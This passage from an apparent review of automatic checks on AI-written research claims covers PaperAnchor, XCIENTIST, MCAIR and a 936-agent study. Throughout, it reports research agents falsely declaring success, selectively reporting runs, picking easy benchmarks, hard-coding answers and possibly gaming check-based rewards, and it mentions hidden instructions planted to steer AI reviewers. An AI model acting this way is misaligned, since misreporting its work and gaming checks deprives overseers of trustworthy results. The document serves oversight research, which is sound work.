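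PaperAnchor, by Nguyen and Bagci, is stricter. For each number it adds or changes, the agent writes a "recipe", a few lines of Python that calculate the unrounded value from the raw data. A program reruns the recipe and checks that the result rounds to the printed number. The recipe has to read a data file that existed before the writing session, so the agent can't create a file to supply the number. The recipe also can't contain the printed number or take its data from prose notes.

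Nguyen and Bagci planted 138 errors in 24 drafts, up to six in each, to find out when such a check should run. Most made the draft's method look better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then revised each draft in response to an LLM review.

| Type of check | Planted errors left per paper | Agent turns per paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| The agent can run the check if it chooses | 2.96 | 6.6 |
| No check, but the system refuses some edits at random | 2.71 | 16.5 |
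| Claude Opus 5.5 audits the finished paper and the agent revises it | 0.12 | 14.0 |
| The agent gets a message after each edit | 0 | 8.7 |
| The system refuses any edit that fails | 0 | 19.9 |
| The system inserts numbers from recipes | 0 | 7.8 |

For this agent, having the option to run the check made almost no difference, but automatic checking removed every planted error. A message worked as well as a refusal and took fewer than half as many turns. It worked even when the prompt told the agent not to weaken the paper's headline results. One drawback was that agents that had to write recipes added only 10 to 13 new numbers per paper, compared with about 31 without the rule.

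The experiment was a favourable test for PaperAnchor, because every planted error was in a number that already had a correct recipe. In a separate sample of numbers that agents had written themselves, people found 16 errors by recalculating the values. PaperAnchor caught 14 of them but also flagged 27 correct numbers. For the two errors it missed, the recipe calculated something slightly different from what the sentence described. In one, the agent counted 14 data series, but two were variants of others, so the sentence should have given 12.

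Other systems apply a similar rule to whole claims, though there is little evidence so far that this helps. AutoPaper, described in *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026), accepts, narrows or rejects each claim depending on its evidence. *ResearchLoop* (2026) keeps a statement as a hypothesis until its evidence meets the requirements for that kind of claim, but doesn't assert that this improves research. *Paper Pilot* (2026) requires each claim to link to evidence, but its developers haven't yet built the software to check those links.

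### XCIENTIST and the claim drift rate

Wang and colleagues built XCIENTIST, a research system that links its claims to code and earlier literature as well as to results. Its "evidence graph" is a database that stores passages, methods, limitations, baselines and test conditions from about 50,000 computer-science papers. The system uses the graph to propose a design and to choose how to test it.

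A "validation contract" then sets out the goal of each stage, the files the agent may change, the outputs it must produce and what counts as finished. One agent does the work and another inspects the files. A written summary of progress isn't enough to pass. For example, the system has to test each component of a new design by switching it off and rerunning the experiment.

In a traffic-forecasting project, XCIENTIST was supposed to add corrections to an existing model but at first replaced it. Later versions restored the model. In another project, on memory for AI agents, some of the component tests were missing, so Wang and colleagues credited the improvement to the complete system rather than to any one part.

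Their audit looks at three relations that may have to hold for a claim:

- Evidence to idea: the cited source supports what the claim attributes to it.
- Idea to implementation: the code that ran matches the design credited with the result.
- Experiment to claim: the experiments support the claim's scope and certainty.

The last relation is the closest to comparing a conclusion with a table. For each relation, the claim drift rate is

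$$\text{CDR} = \frac{D + U}{N}$$

where $D$ is the number of claims with a confirmed mismatch, $U$ the number that the auditor can't verify and $N$ the number of claims to which the relation applies.

Wang and colleagues compared XCIENTIST with three other systems on three research tasks, covering nine combinations of task and relation. XCIENTIST had the lowest rate in all nine, ranging from 3.6% to 16.7%, while the other systems' rates ranged from 10% to 100%. A claim can appear under more than one relation, so the published counts are of records, not separate claims.

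| System | Records | Confirmed mismatches | Unverifiable | Claim drift rate | Confirmed mismatches after a second review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (0.8%) | 26 (7.2%) | 8.0% | 4 (1.1%) |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (0.9%) | 56 (50.5%) | 51.4% | 9 (8.1%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5.4%) | 65 (58.6%) | 64.0% | 16 (14.4%) |
| The AI Scientist (version that writes its own code) | 122 | 7 (5.7%) | 51 (41.8%) | 47.5% | 23 (18.9%) |

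The combined rate for the other three systems is 54.1%, 46 percentage points above XCIENTIST's, and unverifiable claims account for 43 of those points. EvoScientist had almost the same share of confirmed mismatches as XCIENTIST, so the first audit mainly shows that XCIENTIST keeps better records.

For the second review, GPT-6 Astra searched for more evidence on all 198 unverifiable records. It found support for about two thirds of the 172 from the other systems and mismatches in 34. It found only one mismatch among XCIENTIST's 26. Missing records had therefore hidden some real errors, and XCIENTIST's advantage on confirmed mismatches is larger than it first appeared, though much smaller than the gap in claim drift rates.

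Wang and colleagues audited their own system, which they had designed to keep the kinds of records the audit looks for. The systems also made different claims, and the comparison doesn't show whether the evidence graph, the contracts or something else caused the difference in results.

People reviewed 20 selected records and kept the automated label for 14. They changed the other six, five labelled unverifiable and one labelled a mismatch, to "supported". The reviewers could look for evidence that the automated audit didn't have, so this isn't a clean test of the audit's accuracy, but it suggests that some of the claims behind the published rates were sound.

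### Checking an interpretation against a chart

A correctly calculated statistic can still mislead, for example when one unusual data point has a large effect on a correlation. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Do the Numbers Match the Plot?*, present EDAgent, which looks for such problems before it writes a report. For each important finding, it keeps a verification record with six parts:

- the result the code produced
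- a feature of the data that could make the interpretation too broad
- a chart drawn to look for that feature
- what the chart shows
- a decision to retain, qualify or reconsider the interpretation
- the wording allowed in the report

In one example, EDAgent found a correlation of −0.340 between horsepower and sales for passenger vehicles. The chart showed one car far from the rest, a Dodge Viper with about 450 horsepower and low sales, and no clear trend among the others. EDAgent kept the number but added that the correlation might depend on the Viper. It didn't recalculate the correlation without that car to check, because it can't return to the statistics after drawing its charts.

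Fu and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to score 87 EDAgent reports on public datasets from 1 to 5. In total, 93.1% of reports got the top score for using charts to check statistics, 87.4% for factual accuracy and agreement with the charts, and only 52.9% for warning about problems in the data. GPT-5.1 also interprets the charts and writes the reports in EDAgent, so it may miss its own errors when scoring. It scored each report only once, and Fu and colleagues didn't test a version without the chart check. The scores therefore don't show that the check makes conclusions more accurate.

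### Detecting a false report from inside the model

Another approach uses signals from the model itself. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, studied agents that report completing a task as requested when they haven't. In some tasks, the agent couldn't open a file it needed. The researchers labelled these runs unfaithful if the agent guessed the answer and reported success, and faithful if it admitted the problem. They collected 3,210 runs, 940 of them unfaithful, from three small open-weight models.

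MCAIR uses a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. At each step it estimates the risk of an unfaithful report as

$$\text{risk} = \sigma(w \cdot z + b)$$

Here $z$ is a list of numbers describing the model's activity at the first step, over the last two or three steps and at the current step. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and the function $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. If the risk is above 0.5, MCAIR prompts the agent to review its evidence and disclose any failed step or substitute source. MCAIR checks the risk again before the agent submits its final report.

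The probe outperformed two LLM judges, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, even when the judges could read the agent's full record. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.786 and 0.801 depending on the model, while the best judge scored between 0.702 and 0.766. Neither judge is among the strongest models of late 2026, so a stronger current model might close the gap.

Xu and colleagues tested the correction step on two of the models with three different prompts. On average, the share of unfaithful runs fell from 56.9% to 16.3%. This is a drop of 40.6 percentage points, or about 70% in relative terms, though the paper's abstract calls it a reduction of 40.6%. A prompt asking for honesty also helped. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 80.9% with a prompt that pressed the agent to finish, 33.1% with the honesty prompt alone, and 9.8% with the honesty prompt and MCAIR together.

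It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the probe. Xu and colleagues compared MCAIR with different starting prompts, but not with an agent that gets the same review instructions at every step regardless of risk. The probe may also partly detect that a task has failed, because every unfaithful run came from a task the agent couldn't complete as asked, while many faithful runs came from ordinary tasks.

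MCAIR requires access to a model's internal activity, which users of most commercial models don't have. The researchers also didn't test it on conclusions that contradict a table. Their test tasks involved failed steps, and an agent that leaves an old sentence unchanged after a rerun may show no sign of such failures.

### Correct numbers in a wrong sentence

A system can insert every number correctly and still produce a false sentence. Suppose an agent gets an accuracy of 0.742 for the baseline and 0.751 for the new method. It writes "The new method improves accuracy from [baseline] to [new method]", with placeholders for the two numbers. It then fixes a bug, and the new method's accuracy falls to 0.731. The system updates the sentence to "The new method improves accuracy from 0.742 to 0.731", which is false because the new method is now less accurate than the baseline.

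One remedy would be to link the verb to the results as well. The agent could record that "improves" requires the second number to be higher, and the software could block the paper if a rerun reverses the order. This would catch the error above, but it wouldn't show whether a difference is larger than the variation between seeds unless the agent also specified a statistical test.

Broader descriptions are harder to link to a calculation. Meng and colleagues report that ScientistOne's checks missed exaggerated phrases such as "near-optimal". The checks also missed a false description in a paper whose reported score was correct. The paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed set of routing rules that never called one.

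## What these checks add to human oversight of AI research assistants

Proposed methods of scalable oversight include having two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, having one model criticise another's answers, and splitting a task into parts small enough for a person to check. Each method depends on work being easier to check than to do.

Formal mathematics is the extreme case, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so people can rely on a theorem before anyone understands its proof. *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track (Torres, 2026) describes mathematicians trying to extract a readable proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis from a verified one that nobody yet understands. Empirical research has no equivalent, because no program can certify that an experiment was a good test of its question. But a program can often settle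 whether a sentence agrees with a table, which leaves people less to check.

### More papers than people can review

Between January and April 2026, the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich generated 1,000 economics papers on the effects of policies such as taxes and subsidies. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, write that they didn't know how good the papers were, because paying skilled people to review them all would have cost too much. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) also reports that its agents produced results faster than people could review them. It cites another example, a Google system called ScientistTwo that wrote 86 papers, of which human reviewers read 33.

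Scientists who use a chatbot for smaller tasks don't follow up on everything either. *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists exchanged with ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request required more expertise. They may have checked other answers without telling ChatGPT.

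According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, human reviewers miss most of the errors that experimenters insert into papers, agree only weakly with one another and improve little with training. An automatic check can therefore be useful even if it misses some errors too.

### Why comparing a claim with a file is cheap

A person or program can check "The new method improves accuracy" against the invented table from the first section by finding two numbers and seeing which is larger. Judging whether the research behind that sentence used a fair baseline and a suitable dataset usually takes an expert.

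Experts who can confirm errors are scarce, even when checking a paper with AI costs little. The blog post *AI checks papers for errors* quotes a news report on the Black Spatula Project, which uses AI to look for mistakes in published papers. Analysing a paper cost between 15 cents and a few dollars, and the system was wrong about an error around 10% of the time. The project's greatest bottleneck was finding experts to confirm each alleged error.

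The comparison also doesn't depend on the agent's account of its own work. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, a LessWrong post, describes six agents that used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code to attempt four research ideas. Three of the attempts failed, and the post lists "overexcitement" among the agents' recurring faults, meaning they declared success despite obvious failures. The newer agents in the audits described earlier also claimed work they hadn't done. A supervisor who reads only an agent's summary or written reasoning may get the same overly optimistic account, whereas the result files come from the code that ran.

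The check does rely on those files, however, so it can't catch a mistake that is already in them.

### Faults that leave every number correct

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* tested two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, for four faults that comparing text with results could miss. The researchers invented a task that the models couldn't have seen in training. The systems had to develop a method for classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as whether a string contained exactly three triangles.

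The researchers tested whether the systems chose convenient benchmarks by offering them 20 datasets of graded difficulty under meaningless names and asking them to pick four. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, even though the order changed each time. The AI Scientist took 18.0% of its choices from the easiest of five tiers when given no earlier scores, but 47.1% when given the best previous score on each dataset. Good results on four easy datasets can mislead readers even when they are reported accurately.

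To check for leaked test data, the researchers mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test items, so a method that didn't train on them could expect at most about 80% or 70% accuracy. Neither system trained on the test data. But The AI Scientist reported accuracy above 97% in four of its 20 runs, after using only part of the supplied data or making its own. Its papers sometimes didn't mention the change in data. A program that compared the reported score with the score in its file would presumably have found a match.

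The third test offered two equally valid measures of accuracy, one of which the researchers had made look worse. The systems didn't favour the flattering measure. Their choice depended partly on which one the instructions listed first. Under one ordering, Agent Laboratory reported only the first-listed measure in all 20 runs.

The last test checked for selective reporting. The researchers gave each system's selection step five finished projects, ranked by their scores on the training and validation data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the top-ranked project had the worst test score. A selection that ignored test scores, as good practice requires, would not have changed.

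| System | Chose the top-ranked project, before → after | Chose the bottom-ranked project, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% → 43.5% | 1.0% → 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist | 82.0% → 31.5% | 0% → 49.0% |

Newer agents select results too, as those in InnovationEval did when they submitted their best runs with little or no disclosure.

The invented example shows how large this effect can be. The baseline there has a mean accuracy of 0.742 and a standard deviation of 0.012 between seeds. If an agent ran that same baseline 40 times with different seeds and the scores followed a normal distribution, the best score would on average be

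$$0.742 + 2.16 \times 0.012 \approx 0.768$$

where 2.16 is the expected maximum of 40 draws, in standard deviations. The agent could report a gain of 2.6 percentage points without having changed anything. Both scores would be in the result files, and the sentence comparing them would be true.

Selection can also happen across a set of papers. ScientistTwo attempted 107 problems, and its 86 papers cover the problems on which it beat the best human result. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report both numbers in *ScientistTwo*, but checking any one paper wouldn't reveal the other 21 attempts.

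Logs and code helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, the auditor in the test described earlier, with all four faults, but by different amounts.

| Fault | Correct, paper alone | Correct, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best runs | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |

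Leakage shows the largest gain, probably because the line of code that mixes the datasets is direct evidence. An auditor with every file available must still judge whether a benchmark suits a question. The test was easier than real auditing. Each prompt named the fault to look for. Leakage and misused metrics were rare or absent in the systems' own projects, so the researchers planted examples and edited the logs to match.

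*The More You Automate, the Less You See* recommends that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-written paper. This seems reasonable, since the agent produces both anyway.

### Keeping the record away from the agent

If an agent invents a table and saves it as a result file, the text, the table and the file will all agree. The judge of the 135 AI-written papers found very few hard-coded results, but a check that relies on the agent's files offers little protection against them.

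One defence is to have separate software record what the agent does. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant that keeps such a record in a hash-chained notebook. Each entry lists the tool the agent used, its inputs, the time, the model, and the files it read and wrote, with a fingerprint of each file's contents. In a hash chain, each entry also includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so if an old entry is changed, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next entry.

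The record has gaps. The software doesn't fingerprint files above 512 MB and notes only their size and time stamp. When the assistant hands work to a specialist agent, the software reconstructs the steps afterwards from the specialist's own record, so an error in that record could carry over.

Even a complete record shows only that a script wrote a table, not that the script measured anything. An agent could type invented numbers into the script and the notebook would accurately record the result, so someone would have to read the code to catch this. Nam and colleagues did something close to this for ScientistTwo. They reran the code behind each reported number, looked for violations of the task's rules, and compared the written method with the code line by line. They report that all the papers passed, but they were auditing a system they had developed.

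*Symposium* (2026) proposes a similar separation for whole research communities, with a shared history kept apart from the agents working on it. It argues that better agents will still sometimes fail, possibly when the stakes are high. If agents build on one another's results, researchers need to be able to review any of those results, and the agents' speed makes this harder.

### What 936 agents found by reading text and by running code

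*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and 41 co-authors, describes the largest experiment so far in which agents checked one another. Maier (2026) summarises it in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed each other's work. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Most of the experiments trained or examined small open-weight language models, so other agents could rerun them.

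The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them, or about 2,050 numbers per study. At one minute per number, a person would need 34 hours to check a single study. Agents that recomputed headline findings from the saved files reproduced every claim they tested. About a third of the 62 agents in the first laboratory also announced corrections to their own claims before publishing.

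Their interpretations were much less reliable. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect. A misleading claim can also match its data exactly. For example, one group of agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which occur when a program sends requests too quickly, and presented the plot as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

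One laboratory's agents founded a journal that handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each. Its referees read only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. The objection therefore barely helped to tell the two apart. The journal's agent editor concluded that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

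When a lack of credit stopped the referees for a while, the editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it had found a mismatch between code and claim in each:

- a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key
- a prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover
- a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer

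Another agent audited its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not a significant result. All four papers could have passed a comparison with their own output files.

A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 (49%) overturned the study's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%). The referees' labels were therefore a poor guide to which criticisms would change a conclusion. An editor who followed up only the major ones would have missed 24 of the 101 that did. These figures don't measure how many criticisms were valid, because a criticism can be right without overturning a conclusion.

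Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) describes the agents' research as rigorous but in need of human guidance. The evidence for rigour is weaker than that suggests. Part of the evidence is that two Gemini models, reading only the text, scored the agents' papers about two points higher for rigour on a 10-point scale than 202 human preprints. In a separate test in the study, all 21 text-only judge set-ups failed a sanity check that used scrambled words. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replication.

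### How many flags are right

Suppose a checker reads 400 reports with 50 claims each. Of the 20,000 claims, 1.5% are wrong. The checker catches 90% of the wrong claims but also flags 5% of the correct ones. These numbers are invented, though the error rate is close to the one in the investment memos.

| | Wrong claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 270 | 985 | 1,255 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 18,715 | 18,745 |
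| Total | 300 | 19,700 | 20,000 |

Only 270 of the 1,255 flags are right, about one in five. In general, if $r$ is the share of claims that are wrong, $q$ the share of those that the checker catches and $e$ its false-alarm rate, the precision is

$$\frac{rq}{rq + (1-r)e} = \frac{0.015 \times 0.9}{0.015 \times 0.9 + 0.985 \times 0.05} \approx 0.215$$

A checker with this precision can still save a lot of work. A person would find 90% of the errors by reading 1,255 claims, or 6% of the total. To find as many by reading claims at random, they would have to read about 18,000. At two minutes per claim, that is 42 hours instead of 600.

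But the flags would be useless as an automatic test for accepting or rejecting reports. A report with 50 correct claims would have a 92% chance of at least one false alarm ($1 - 0.95^{50}$). People who find four out of five flags wrong may also stop looking carefully at the fifth.

Catching more errors would hardly improve the checker's precision. Even if it caught all 300 wrong claims, only 23% of its flags would be right. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% instead would raise that figure to 73%. This favours checks that compare numbers directly, provided they find the right numbers. The definition of a flag also matters, because most of the results that Alfaqeeh and colleagues' number tracer didn't certify were traceable.

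A second checker can also help. If it were as accurate as the first and their errors were independent, 83% of the claims flagged by both would be wrong, but both would flag only 81% of the errors. Real checkers' errors are rarely independent. Agents in the 936-agent study shared blind spots because many ran on the same family of models. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* therefore recommends combining different kinds of checks, such as models from different developers, reruns, formal checks and people.

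Tests of checkers often contain far more errors than real reports do, which inflates the checkers' precision. The auditor in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* found 78.3% of the faults, with a 30% false-alarm rate. Half of the test projects had a fault, so about 72% of its flags were right. If only one project in ten had a fault, about 22% of its flags would be right.

*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a research system that saves checkpoints and records where its results come from. The system's developers collected 50 claims from each of three research agents and tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could pick out corrupted ones. On DiscoveryAgent's claims, GPT-5.6 Sol had an F1 score of 0.965, close to the maximum of 1. F1 depends partly on precision, so the score would be lower in a collection of reports where very few claims were wrong.

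Checkers are also improving quickly. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested how many errors language models find in economics papers. The first reasoning models found around 30%. About 18 months later, by February 2026, the best models found five in six, and in July Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol found 99%. The 99% is for papers with a single error, and models found a smaller share when a paper had several. It also measures recall, which a checker could bring to 100% by flagging everything. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision separately, with an older model. They also found that the models' stated confidence was too unreliable to decide which papers could skip human review.

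### A dispute over 872 errors in astrophysics

In November 2026, Casey Handmer announced in a widely shared post that Claude Opus 5.5 had helped find 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) argues that many of the errors were the AI's own. Durrett, a computer scientist, asked his colleague Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, to look at a few papers that Torrey knew.

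The first error on the list concerned a simulation of how the amount of heavy elements in galaxies changes over time. Astronomers estimate that amount from a galaxy's light, using calibrations that don't always agree. According to the audit, the simulation matched observations only because the paper had mixed calibrations. Torrey thought "match" was perhaps generous, but that the evidence supported it and it wasn't an error. The audit's proposed correction relied heavily on a single calibration, which astronomers generally avoid because individual calibrations are uncertain.

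The announcement also made the audit sound larger than it was. It mentioned 50,000 audited papers, but most were checked only for surface problems such as plagiarism, retractions and AI-written text, and those checks found very little. The 872 alleged errors came from a closer look at 659 papers.

Torrey chose papers he knew, so his few cases don't give a false-alarm rate for the whole list, but they do show what kind of claim makes a false alarm hard to rule out. Whether a simulation "matches" observations depends on how close a match has to be and which observations to trust, so it took a specialist to settle the question. If the audit had reported that a sentence gave 0.84 where the paper's table had 0.48, anyone could have confirmed it in a minute.

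Mathematics has fewer disputes of this kind, because an error in a proof is easier to pin down. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five mistakes were real. One was in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, in a proof the mathematician had long had doubts about. Five out of five is encouraging, but a checker whose flags are right only about half the time could produce the same result. The papers were also in research areas familiar to Castillo-Ramirez, so an expert was already available to check each flag.

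### Rewarding agents for passing the check

Developers could also use these checks in training, by rewarding an agent when its reports agree with its result files. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) cites related work by Falck and colleagues, who trained a research agent to replicate papers and used automatically generated grading criteria as the reward. Agreement between text and files would be an attractive reward because a program can calculate it for every report.

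An agent trained to pass the check could learn to do so without becoming more accurate. It could report fewer numbers, write "competitive" where "worse" would be true, or save a convenient number to a result file before quoting it. This is an argument about what training might do, not a finding about agents trained this way.

The closest evidence comes from agents that were not being trained. In the PaperAnchor experiment, agents that had to supply a calculation for every new number added far fewer numbers. They may have been avoiding the extra work, but a reward for passing could also encourage agents to add fewer numbers. The test with reversed scores showed that research systems favour whatever looks good on a score they can see, but the score affected which project a system selected and did not change the model.

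Torres mentions cases reported by Retraction Watch, a site that tracks problems in published research, in which people hid instructions in figures to steer AI reviewers. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* raises the concern that research agents could do something similar, but doesn't test it. A program that only compares numbers is safer than a language model here because it can't follow hidden instructions. It still depends on the files it reads, which is another reason to keep the record out of the agent's control.

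Developers could test for gaming by rewarding an agent for passing one check and keeping a second check out of training. For example, they could train the agent to pass an automatic comparison of its reports with its files, and have people examine a random sample of its claims before and after training. They would also need to count the claims in each report, since an agent can avoid errors by saying less. If the automatic score rose but people found as many misleading claims as before, the agent would have learned to game the automatic check.
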